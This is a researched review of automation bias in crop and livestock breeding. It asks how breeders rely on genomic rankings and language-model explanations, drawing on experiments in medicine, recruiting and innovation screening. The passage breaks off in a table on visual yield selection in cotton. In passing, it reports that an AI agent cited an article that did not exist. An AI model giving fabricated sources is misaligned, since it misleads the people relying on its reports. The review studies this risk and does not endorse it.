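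*From Genomic Prediction to Genomic Design* (2025), an opinion piece, presents the breeder's problem as a choice between two candidates. One has the highest predicted yield, and the other carries a rare combination of genes that could provide disease resistance five years from now. A ranking based on next year's yield always places the first higher. The piece proposes training software in simulated breeding programmes to plan over many generations, but it reports no results. A simpler remedy is to use the predictions to choose complementary parents, which raised genetic gain in wheat simulations by Ben-Sadoun and colleagues.

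## Why people rely too much on model recommendations

A genomic ranking with an accuracy of 0.5 leaves most of the best lines outside its top tenth, so a breeder who uses it needs to catch at least some of its mistakes. People in other jobs often fail to catch mistakes in a computer's advice, even on cases they could have judged correctly alone. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments on this problem, known as automation bias, with 19,774 participants in total. Medicine was the most common setting, and none of the experiments involved breeding or farming. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures automation bias among breeders, so the breeding examples below are hypothetical unless they name a programme.

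### Telling reliance from agreement

To know whether someone relied on advice, a researcher needs to know what the person thought before seeing it, what the advice was, and what the person finally decided. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that has four outcomes:

| First judgement | Model's advice | Final judgement | Outcome |
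|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the model |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |

Suppose a breeder plans to discard a wheat line because its straw is weak, but the model recommends the line. If she is right about the line but advances it because of the recommendation, she has over-relied on the model. If the line is good and she still discards it, she has under-relied on the model.

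Researchers turn the four outcomes into two rates:

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

relative AI reliance = correct reliance on the model / (correct reliance on the model + under-reliance)

A person who always follows the correct judgement, whether their own or the model's, scores 1 on both rates. A breeder who copies the model's list scores 0 on the first rate and 1 on the second.

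The scheme leaves out every case where the first judgement and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the advice made a difference. Agreement can be high even when the breeder doesn't rely on the model. If a model recommends 50 of 400 lines, and a breeder who hasn't seen the list picks 50 at random, the two will agree on about 78% of the lines, mainly because both reject most of them.

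*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used a looser definition of over-reliance, counting any acceptance of wrong advice, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. Published rates are therefore hard to compare. Ordinary breeding records are even less informative. At Saatzucht Donau, for example, the breeder could see the GEBVs when she chose, so the records don't include an earlier judgement, made without them, to compare with her final one.

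### From a score to a decision

A breeder might open a spreadsheet of 2,000 wheat lines, sorted by GEBV for yield, to choose 200 for next year's trials. She also has one plot yield per line, some early disease scores and her own field notes, but these are in other columns or files.

The breeder reads each line's GEBV before anything else about it. People tend to keep their final estimate too close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. It is sensible for her to move her estimate somewhat towards the GEBV, because it carries real information, but she may be anchoring if she would have judged the same line differently after reading her field notes first. In two of the studies that Romeo and Conti review, Agudo and colleagues asked 240 people to assess a defendant's guilt. Those who saw the computer's advice before forming a view were more likely to agree with it when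 it was wrong. But when Cabitza and colleagues tried both orders with radiologists and cardiologists, readings were more accurate overall when the advice came first, although wrong advice also had more influence.

A breeder who has seen a line's high rank may look mainly for reasons to keep it. Gaube and colleagues observed this in doctors who diagnosed chest X-rays with advice. The radiologists among them rated advice lower if they thought it came from an AI, but still relied on it. A single summary score can lead people to check even less. Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people choose job applicants from a dashboard, and those who saw one overall matching score checked less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. Their decisions were no worse, so less checking isn't always harmful. Still, a breeder who sorts on a selection index, a weighted sum of several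 traits, might never notice that the line in 30th place has poor resistance to Fusarium.

The decimal places may also mislead her. The spreadsheet might show a GEBV of 0.2563 tonnes per hectare for the 200th line and 0.2557 for the 201st, a difference of 0.6 kg per hectare when each prediction has a typical error of about 350 kg. Because the first number is larger, it is easy to treat the cutoff between them as evidence that the 200th line is better. The evidence that people do this is indirect, because none of the experiments described here varied the number of decimal places. In the closest study, by Keding and Meissner, 150 senior executives made research and development investment decisions. AI advice improved their decisions, but they overestimated its reliability, apparently because it seemed objective.

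The statistician who fitted the model, the manager who set the number of trial places and the breeder who signs off the selection share responsibility for such a list. Each may assume that someone else has checked it. A breeder may also find it easier to defend a failed line that the model recommended than one she advanced against its recommendation. This is plausible, but the evidence that responsibility matters is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for policymakers, lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues found that stressing people's responsibility did not significantly increase their checking, and Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks support as a remedy.

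Workload probably matters more. At two minutes a line, the breeder would need about 67 hours to read the notes on all 2,000 lines, but less than seven to read those on the top 200. Cao and colleagues found that people who had less time to decide stayed closer to the AI's suggestion, though the effect was weaker in a spatial reasoning task than in a counting task. People often choose to check less. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or they had confidence in the AI. Some noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking properly, including one who realised it when the AI cited an article that did not exist.

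A breeder rarely gets a clear warning that a prediction is wrong. A poor line with a high GEBV looks like any other line on the spreadsheet, and she may need two more seasons of trials to discover the error.

### Good candidates below the cut

The breeder in the example will probably look at the 200 lines above the cut and at few of the other 1,800. At an accuracy of 0.5, those 1,800 include about 136 of the 200 best lines, so about one in 13 of them is among the best. If she samples 20 of the 1,800, her sample will contain one or two of the best lines on average, and she will find them only if she can recognise them from a single plot. She could easily conclude that looking below the cut is a waste of time.

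A ranked list makes omission errors especially easy, because a line in 900th place has no flag to draw a breeder's attention, and its low score gives a poor first impression to any breeder who does look at it.

In five studies by Matzen and colleagues, people searching pictures with computer help had more trouble noticing that the computer had missed a target (an omission error) than that it had marked something harmless (a commission error). Experience may not help much with omission errors. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The least experienced made the most commission errors, which in this study meant accepting a risk category that was too high, but omission errors were about equally common at every level of experience. If the same is true in breeding, experience would help breeders more with removing poor lines from the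 recommended list than with finding good lines the model left off it.

When a recommended line does badly in later trials, the breeder may become more careful with similar recommendations. But discarded lines get no further trials, so even long experience with a model teaches her little about the good lines it misses.

### How large the effect is

Wrong advice can make experts much less accurate. In the mammogram study, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among highly experienced radiologists when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Bond and colleagues studied 30 doctors who read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A wrong automatic diagnosis lowered accuracy from 85% to 42% among specialist trainees in cardiology and from 86% to 27% among the other doctors. These figures cover only the cases in which the advice was wrong.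 The overall harm depends on how common such cases are and on how much the advice helps in the rest.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each paired with a greenhouse gas figure, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers labelled the figures as coming from an AI, but had written them themselves and put errors into some. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

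Half the participants had to type in the right number whenever they rejected a figure. This group rejected fewer of the wrong figures, but also fewer of the correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. It was slightly higher in the raw results, at 68% compared with 66%. The extra work made people more willing to accept any figure they were shown. A breeding programme would have a similar arrangement if breeders had to justify each override in writing but could accept the model's choices with one click.

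Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A breeder might spot an impossible plant height at once but miss that the model's training data didn't include a line's main parent.

People with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate, though Beck and colleagues measured attitudes for only 44% of the participants. The design also favoured suspicion because four of the seven figures were wrong, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for one who accepted everything. The same suspicion could lower accuracy if the tool were usually right. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because it was too small or because people were already trying.

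Bengio and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that automation bias grows when correcting the system takes effort and when people view AI favourably. They also report that people follow wrong advice more if they like mental shortcuts or think the system's judgement is better than their own, and that slow, deliberate thinking reduces the bias. Their claim that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour has mixed support. Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, but in the greenhouse gas experiment it made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong.

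People can partly tell good advice from bad. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, the kind an organisation would most want a human to check. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The suggestions raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the AI had answered correctly and made no significant difference on the others. Many people who accepted a wrong suggestion would probably have been wrong without it, but the looser definition of over-reliance would still include them.

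Knowing the limits of one's own judgement also helps. Martin (2026) analysed data on 227 radiologists who diagnosed X-rays with and without AI. Those who were less accurate alone gained more from the AI, and so did those whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy. Most breeders would struggle to work out their own accuracy, because they never learn how good the discarded lines were.

### Results that found little bias, or distrust

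Three of the studies in the review found no automation bias. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's study, participants deciding whether to end teachers' contracts were more willing to act on a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name rather than a Dutch one. Selten and colleagues, who tested 124 police officers, and Bashkirova and Krpan, who studied mental health diagnoses, found that people accepted recommendations mainly when these matched their own judgement. This confirmation bias could also affect breeders. A breeder who believes in one of her crosses might accept the model's high ranking of its offspring but dismiss a low one. Her overrides would make her look independent, even though the model would rarely change her mind.

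Romeo and Conti don't think these results disprove automation bias. They point out that the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study followed AI advice they had rated poorly, and that mental health practitioners are unusually reluctant to use AI. Both biases may well exist, and the balance between them may depend on how strong a view the person already holds. A breeder has firm opinions about a few dozen favourite lines and almost none about the rest of the 2,000. She may dispute the model's recommendations about her favourites and follow them for the other lines.

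People can also distrust a model that predicts better than they do. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even when it outperformed humans. Breeders see many such mistakes, because even a useful ranking puts some below-average lines near the top. A breeder who remembers those mistakes might stop using the model.

Some knowledge of AI can lead people to rely on it too much. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 people to use AI advice to identify aircraft. Those who knew least about AI tended to ignore the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to relying on it when they should. A short training course in genomic selection could therefore make some breeders trust model recommendations too much.

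### Better models and less effort

If a model rarely makes mistakes, checking its output rarely pays. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), turned this into a simple mathematical model. A person has to accept or reject a candidate and sees a prediction from a machine. She can then follow the prediction, or pay a cost C to check the candidate and learn the truth. If P is the probability that the candidate is good, given the prediction, she checks only when:

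C ≤ P ≤ 1 − C

Suppose half the candidates are good and checking one costs as much as a 10% risk of a wrong decision. She will check a candidate with an 80% chance of being good but accept one with a 95% chance unseen. Dell'Acqua's formulas then give these results:

| How often the machine alone is right | Candidates she doesn't check | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
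| 87.5% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 94% | 80% | 1.1% |

Raising the machine's accuracy from 75% to 87.5% increases the number of wrong decisions, because the person using it checks fewer candidates. Further improvement reduces the number again. She also saves a good deal of effort, so if her time counts, each improvement leaves her better off. This result assumes that checking always reveals the truth. For a wheat breeder who checks a line against one plot, the check is much less reliable, so she loses less by skipping it.

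Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applicants on mathematical ability, for which the researcher had real test scores. He randomly gave recruiters one of three tools or none, and told them how accurate their tool was. After practice rounds with feedback, 32 applicants counted. The analysis left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below are adjusted for recruiters' characteristics:

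| Tool | Followed its advice | Correct decisions | Seconds per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Right more than 99% of the time | 85% | 85% | 19 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer on each applicant than those with the 85% tool. This supports the idea that people work harder when they know their tool is weak. It doesn't show that the 85% tool made anyone lazy, because its users spent about as long as recruiters with no tool. The number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application did not differ significantly.

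The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point between users of the worse tool and users of the better one, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference approached significance only on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence (p between 0.05 and 0.06). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* nevertheless calls it "clear and striking" that users of the worse tool outperformed the others. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also notes that the instructions contained warmer praise for the better tool, so the wording may have affected recruiters as much as the accuracy figures did.

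Collins points out that the experiment is also strong evidence of under-reliance. Recruiters with the 85% tool were right only 74% of the time, so they would have done much better by accepting all its advice. Even those with the nearly perfect tool rejected about 15% of its recommendations. Experienced recruiters produced most of the gain with the 75% tool but did worse than inexperienced ones with the nearly perfect tool, which suggests that they trusted their own judgement whether or not it was better than the tool's advice.

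Later work addresses parts of this argument but does not repeat the experiment. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research on the cost of keeping people checking. As errors become rarer, an employer has to pay more for consistent vigilance and may sensibly accept an occasional failure. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports on nurses who had to identify emergencies. Misleading predictions led them to misjudge cases that nurses without AI handled easily. The researchers do not attribute this to a lack of effort. The predictions seem to have changed how the nurses interpreted symptoms. If that also happens to breeders, asking them to spend more time on each line may not be enough.

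Relying on a model for a long time could also weaken the skills people need to check its recommendations. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support began. They caution that research on such effects is still early.

### What carries over to breeders

Some of these experiments involved decisions quite similar to those breeders make. The executives in Keding and Meissner's study chose R&D investments, and the recruiters accepted or rejected each applicant on incomplete evidence. The radiologists, like breeders, combined a computer's output with their own trained visual judgement. Wrong advice misled experts in several of these fields, so it probably misleads breeders too.

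The size of the effect is much harder to carry over to breeding. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people, often on tasks they had no particular reason to care about. Breeders work with the same material for years, discuss it with colleagues and live with the results. Most experiments also present one case at a time and ask for a quick answer, whereas a breeder can return to a list over several weeks, which should reduce the effect of time pressure. But few of the participants had to choose from close to 2,000 candidates, and none had to wait years to learn whether they were right.

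Over-reliance is also harder to define in breeding than with the mammograms, which had a known correct answer. A breeder's prediction and her plot data are both noisy, and neither is clearly right when she makes the decision. If she sets aside a correct hunch because the GEBV disagrees, she may have weighed the evidence properly and been unlucky. A researcher would need many decisions to distinguish bias from bad luck.

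Breeders could test themselves on lines that have already been through several years of trials. They would judge each line on its early data, see its GEBV, and then judge it again. The later trials would give a reasonable estimate of how good the line is. The test set would need to include lines that the programme had discarded, and someone would have to grow those again to find out how good they were.

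## What explanations and language models add to false confidence

A genomic estimated breeding value (GEBV) is only a number, and a breeder might check it better if it came with reasons. Suppose a model ranks a wheat line third of 400, with a note that the prediction rests mostly on relatives tested under irrigation. A breeder who sells to dryland farmers would see from the note that the prediction may not apply to her market, which she couldn't have learned from the GEBV alone.

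In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues set out the general case for giving reasons with a recommendation. Reasons should help people understand the recommendation, spot errors or bias in it and compare it with their own view. They should also save time by letting reviewers concentrate on cases where the reasoning looks weak. Experts may gain most, since they know enough to find the flaws. There is some evidence that reasons improve understanding. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Martens and colleagues in which people understood a model's reasoning much better after reading a short prose account of it, although the account made no difference to how often they agreed with the model.

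*To Trust or to Think* (2021) concluded from earlier experiments that explanations had done little to reduce people's over-reliance on AI systems. When a system was wrong, people who used it still made worse decisions on average than they would have made alone. Language models have since made explanations much easier to produce and to read. None of the experiments below involved breeders.

### An account of the calculation and a case for the answer

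For a GEBV, it is possible to give an exact account of the calculation. Suppose a candidate's two parents are unrelated to each other, and the candidate's relationship with each is 0.5. In unreplicated plots, parent A yielded 1.2 tonnes per hectare above average and parent B 0.3 below. With the same heritability of one third as in the earlier example, the GEBV is:

(0.5/3 × 1.2) + (0.5/3 × −0.3) = 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 tonnes per hectare

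Parent A contributes +0.20 and parent B −0.05, and nothing else went into the prediction. The breeder can now look up parent A's plot. If the plot lay on an unusually fertile strip, she has good reason to doubt the GEBV.

A language model might instead write that the candidate inherits strong straw from parent A and should yield well in dry seasons. That could be true, but the prediction model had no data on straw or drought, so neither affected the rank. Communications of the ACM quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis on how people do the same when they point to a cat's ears to explain how they recognised it, although they didn't recognise it that way. A breeder can test the explanation by giving the language model the same line with the opposite recommendation. If it writes an equally good case, the explanation is not evidence for either choice.

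Some systems combine the two. Analysts often use a method called SHAP, which divides any model's prediction among its inputs:

prediction = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φ₀ is a baseline and each of the other terms is the contribution of one input. A language model can then put the contributions into words. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested such texts on forecasts of a household's electricity use, with language models as judges. In one task, the judges estimated the size of each forecast's error. They were right 42% of the time with the SHAP values and the model's accuracy statistics, and 39% when they also had the prose, a difference that could easily be chance. In another task, the prose seemed to make judges worse at noticing that a forecast was unreliable because its inputs were unlike the training data. Because the judges were language models,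 the study is better evidence about asking one AI to check another than about how breeders would react.

Even an exact account of the calculation doesn't show that the prediction is right. It gives the breeder something that she still needs to check.

### The innovation-screening experiment

The experiment most like an advancement decision took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises. Lane and colleagues asked 228 people, 72 of them classed as experts, to screen 48 real proposals submitted to a 2024 challenge on health equity. The screeners used a list of criteria, some factual and some matters of opinion, to decide whether each proposal was good enough to go on to the next stage. They made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each.

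Screeners worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with both the recommendation and written reasons for it. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of these three conditions. The reasons were persuasive text of the kind described above and did not show how GPT-4 had reached its recommendation.

The recommendations strongly influenced screeners. Those without AI agreed with GPT-4's unseen verdict 54% of the time, while those who saw it agreed about 75% of the time. These figures come from *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the latest version of the paper by the technology company Okoone. The 2025 conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports a similar increase of "19%". This almost certainly means 19 percentage points, the figure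 given in an abstract from the same year reposted by the website Ethical Psychology (2025).

Adding reasons mattered most when GPT-4 recommended rejection. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the paper, screeners who saw the reasons followed GPT-4 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the verdict when it failed a proposal on a matter of opinion. The reasons made no difference when it failed a proposal on a matter of fact. Experts and non-experts behaved alike, but the study defined experts loosely, as people who worked for, funded or reviewed for MIT Solve.

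The versions differ on whether people who saw the AI's reasons made better decisions than people who had no AI. In the 2025 conference version, both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, and the reasons brought no further improvement. In the 2026 revision, only the recommendations without reasons improved decisions. Two later accounts report the same result as the revision: De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, a review of AI in product development, and Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press article that quotes the revision.

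Neither account explains the change. The screeners and proposals appear to be the same, so it probably comes from a new analysis or a new way of measuring quality. The 2025 abstract refers to in-depth expert evaluations of the proposals. In the revision, as Okoone describes it, four experts provided the benchmark, and a screener's decision counted as an error if the experts would have decided the opposite. These may not be the same evaluations, but both are expert opinion, and neither is based on what the proposals later achieved. The equivalent in breeding would be to score a junior breeder against four senior colleagues instead of against the next year's trials. There were also only 48 proposals, so GPT-4 can't have been wrong about very many, and the findings on wrong recommendations may depend on a handful.

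In both versions, adding reasons to a recommendation did not improve decisions. In the revision, De Freitas and colleagues report that screeners who were given reasons spent less effort on the proposals themselves and overruled GPT-4 less often, even where overruling it would have improved the decision. The effect was strongest in borderline cases. The earlier version had found that screeners who clicked more on a factual rejection were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were given reasons. Both findings can be true if reasons help the few people who examine them and give everyone else an excuse not to look further. But people who already doubted a verdict may have clicked more, so the clicks don't show that reading the reasons caused the overrides.

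In the revision, reasons led screeners to pass fewer weak proposals but reject substantially more good ones. That could be a bad trade for a breeding programme, because a genomic ranking with an accuracy of 0.5 already rejects most of the best lines. Every line has some fault, so a language model could write a plausible case against each of them. The borderline cases in breeding are the lines just above and below the cut. Their GEBVs are too close to tell apart, but a paragraph of reasons could make one line look clearly worse than another.

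The effect may be weaker in later trials. Okoone reports that the researchers want to test later stages of evaluation, where people have fewer options and more information. A breeder choosing among 50 lines with yields from several locations has much more data to check a written argument against than one choosing among 400 lines with a single plot each.

### Other experiments with written reasons

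Marusich and colleagues tested whether more persuasive explanations do more harm. They asked 320 online participants to predict whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 predictions and learned after each one whether it was right.

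Accuracy was much the same in all four groups. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The most persuasive texts may also have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but this comes from an unplanned analysis. The explanations didn't help even though participants, unlike breeders, got immediate feedback, which might have taught them to discount bad explanations.

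A study of skin disease in *Nature Medicine*, published in August 2026, compared lay people with primary care doctors. Participants diagnosed conditions from photographs. Some saw only the AI's diagnosis, and others also saw an explanation written by a language model or pictures of similar cases. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives these changes in accuracy:

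| | Diagnosis alone | Diagnosis with written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people, when the AI was right | Smaller gain | +13.4% |
| Lay people, when the AI was wrong | −14.6% | −21.1% |
| Doctors, overall | +25.8% | +17.7% |

Explanations made correct advice help lay people more and wrong advice hurt them more. If the figures are percentage points, an AI with written explanations would have to be right more than about 61% of the time to leave lay people better off than having no AI. In the MIT article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe (2026) adds that lay people found vague, generic explanations more convincing.

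The doctors did better and generally recognised the AI's mistakes, unlike the specialists whom wrong advice misled in the mammogram and electrocardiogram studies. Zewe writes that they performed best with the diagnosis alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is safer to say that explanations didn't make them more accurate. Explanations did make their confidence more closely match whether they were right. A similar effect would be useful in breeding even if it changed no selections, because a breeder who knows which of her choices are uncertain can give those lines extra plots.

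A breeder is like the doctors when she judges a line she has watched for three seasons. She may know so little about each of the other 2,000 lines on the spreadsheet that she is more like the lay participants when she judges those.

One widely quoted result now looks weaker. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus, Feng and Bloch, in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that its answer was right. The first version of the paper presented this as a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 the researchers revised the paper, changed its title and reported that differences in catching errors among the four kinds of support tested fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). The experiment therefore doesn't establish the gap, though it may well be real. The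 revised paper concludes that no single kind of support works best for every task.

A probability is still worth showing. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which people made better decisions when they saw information about uncertainty with a prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. For a breeder, the equivalent is the typical error printed beside each GEBV.

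### When an explanation helps

Explanations help most when they make an answer easier to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's answer about a passage by reading the passage themselves or by working through the AI's explanation. The researcher Vasconcelos notes that both were equally hard, so she was not surprised that people simply accepted the answer. She expects people to engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task.

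Dell'Acqua's model of checking can be used to estimate how much this could matter. If the effort of checking is set at 0.10, a person accepts a candidate with a 95% chance of being good without checking it. If an explanation reduces the effort to 0.02, she checks every candidate with a chance between 2% and 98%, including that one. An explanation has this effect only if it makes the truth easier to find. If it only raises her estimate from 85% to 95% and the effort stays at 0.10, she accepts a candidate that she would otherwise have checked.

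Breeders can sort reasons by how they would verify them. If an image model scores a plot as badly lodged, meaning that the plants have fallen over, the breeder can check the photograph in seconds. If a system recommends a soybean cross for its resistance to root rot and names the gene *Rps1a*, the breeder can look up the Canadian pathogen survey and see that the gene rarely works any more. A statement that a line "should suit drier districts" is just as quick to read, but verifying it takes several seasons of trials. The MIT Solve results are consistent with this, since the reasons swayed screeners on matters of opinion but not on matters of fact, which they could look up.

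Explanations can also make people disagree with a model without making them more accurate. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule a recommendation if the explanation highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate. A breeder might react similarly to an explanation that mentions a parent she dislikes. If overrides rise after a programme adds explanations, that doesn't prove people have become better at catching errors.

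### Language models that advise breeders

A breeder can also ask a language model which parents to cross or which traits to favour. It will almost always answer, even when it has little information about the crop or region.

Chen recorded how experienced rice breeders in southern China chose plants, then assessed how well language models answered practical breeding questions. The models concentrated on breeding workflows and did not adequately cover what he calls the "art of breeding", which includes the intuition and prior knowledge that breeders use in the field. This finding is about the content of the answers, so it doesn't show whether following them would lead to worse rice.

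Such a gap is hard for an inexperienced breeder to see. An answer that gets the order of crossing, selfing and testing right sounds competent, and the inexperienced breeder can't tell from it that an experienced one would also have looked at a trait the model never mentioned. More capable models may not solve this on their own, because much of what experienced breeders know is undocumented. Chen proposes recording this knowledge and combining it with the models.

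The University of Guelph has tried something similar with BeanGPT, its system for suggesting dry bean crosses. BeanGPT draws on more than 314,000 scientific articles and on the breeding programme's own records, which BeanGPT's developer, Yoosefzadeh Najafabadi, calls a memory for the programme. Users enter their growing conditions, goals and disease problems, and the system, according to the university, suggests crosses and explains why each would succeed. The university's description does not make clear whether those explanations trace the calculation or are separate text. If they contain only reasons for success, breeders would have to work out for themselves why each cross might fail.

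There is still little field evidence for BeanGPT. Its first bean, developed over five plant generations, is now growing in the field. Yoosefzadeh Najafabadi says the team succeeded in breeding it for higher yield and disease resistance, but the University of Guelph gives no yields and no comparison with beans from crosses that breeders chose without the system. The programme makes hundreds of crosses a year, and some would probably have produced a good bean without BeanGPT. To test whether the system helps, the programme would have to grow offspring from both kinds of cross in the same trials, preferably scored by people who don't know which is which. Testing whether BeanGPT's explanations help users reject bad suggestions would require a separate comparison between users who see the explanations and users who don't.

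A cheaper test would use old crosses, as the Canadian soybean researchers did, but it is easy to get wrong with a language model. If the notes and articles already record which crosses produced successful varieties, the system can use that information to recommend them. A fair test would have to exclude everything written after each cross was made. A programme can do that with its own notes, but a breeder usually can't tell which results were in a general language model's training data, so crosses whose outcomes are not yet known are the safer test.

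Always having an answer available may also make breeders less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people, who could decline to answer any of the hard questions they were asked. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With advice available, people almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for it or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments don't show how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use, when much of it is right.

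A breeder who is unsure about a line can grow it for another season before deciding, which is often the right choice when she has data from only one plot. A confident paragraph about the line adds no field data, but it could persuade her to discard the line a year too early.

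## Whether breeders or models choose better

In trials in 2014, wheat lines that a breeder had picked from field data yielded about the same as lines grown alongside them that a genomic model had picked from DNA markers. The breeder had information about the plants that wasn't in the model's data, while the model weighted its data the same way for every line, which people find hard to do. How far to trust either one depends on the trait and on whether the breeder has relevant information that the model lacks.

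### What a trained eye catches

Australian sheep classers grade Merino ewes by eye. Australian Wool Innovation's *Merino Lifetime Productivity* (2026) compared their grades with the ewes' later records, using ten year-groups of ewes across five sites. The classers worked without performance data. Ewes graded higher when young tended to have heavier fleeces, longer and stronger wool, and higher body weights. The classers also picked out ewes with sound feet and legs, and measurement-based methods generally don't cover that soundness yet.

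Classers did less well with traits that are hard to see, such as fibre diameter, worm resistance and fertility, and some of their mistakes followed a pattern. The top-graded ewes had somewhat thicker fibres and more wrinkled skin, because both tend to come with heavy fleeces. Older ewes that had reared twins were thinner and had poorer wool, and classers tended to mark them down. A farmer who culled on those grades would lose some of the best mothers in the flock. These are raw comparisons without statistical tests, and the flocks were more varied than usual, which may have made classing look more effective than it is on an ordinary farm.

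The grades were also fairly unstable. On the five-grade scale, about half the ewes kept the same grade from one assessment to the next. If classers had assigned the same proportions of each grade at random, about 42% would have kept theirs. On a three-grade scale, 55 to 60% kept their grade, compared with 37.5% expected by chance. Some of the changes in grade reflected real changes in the ewes, since they aged and the seasons differed.

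A model would have made different mistakes. Some ewes with excellent index values had poor conformation, and some that looked excellent had low index values. Australian Wool Innovation (2026) notes in a companion report on one of the sites that classers downgraded some animals because of a fault. Scoring classers against the index counts those decisions as errors, even if the fault would have made the ewe useless for breeding.

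The sheep project also collected better evidence on how experts use data. From the second assessment on, classers graded the ewes without data, then graded them again after seeing lambing results, breeding values or index values. Australian Wool Innovation has left the second grades for a separate genetic analysis, which should show whether the data improved the classers' choices.

Models can use some of what breeders see once somebody has scored it. CSA News' *Computers Learn to Predict Yield the Same Way Plant Breeders Do* (2024) describes models that predict a crop's performance from traits other than yield, much as experienced breeders do by eye. These models could suit public programmes that can't afford to genotype every early line.

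### How well breeders judge yield by eye

Yield is harder to judge by eye than a ewe's feet. In *Visual Selection for Yield in Cotton Breeding Programs*, Bowman, Bourland and colleagues (2004) had seven breeders in four American states rate cotton plots and compared the ratings with the harvested yields. In Arkansas, three people with very different experience rated the same 188 plots from 0 to 9. The table shows the result if each had kept every plot they rated 6 or higher. The 12 best new lines are those in the top tenth for yield, excluding established varieties planted for comparison.

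| Breeding experience | Correlation with yield | Plots kept | Best new lines kept, of 12 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30 years | 0.51 | 135 | 11 | 9 |
| Over 4 years | 0.48 | 59 | 4 | 4 |
| Under 1 year | 0.36 | 111 | 9 | 7 |

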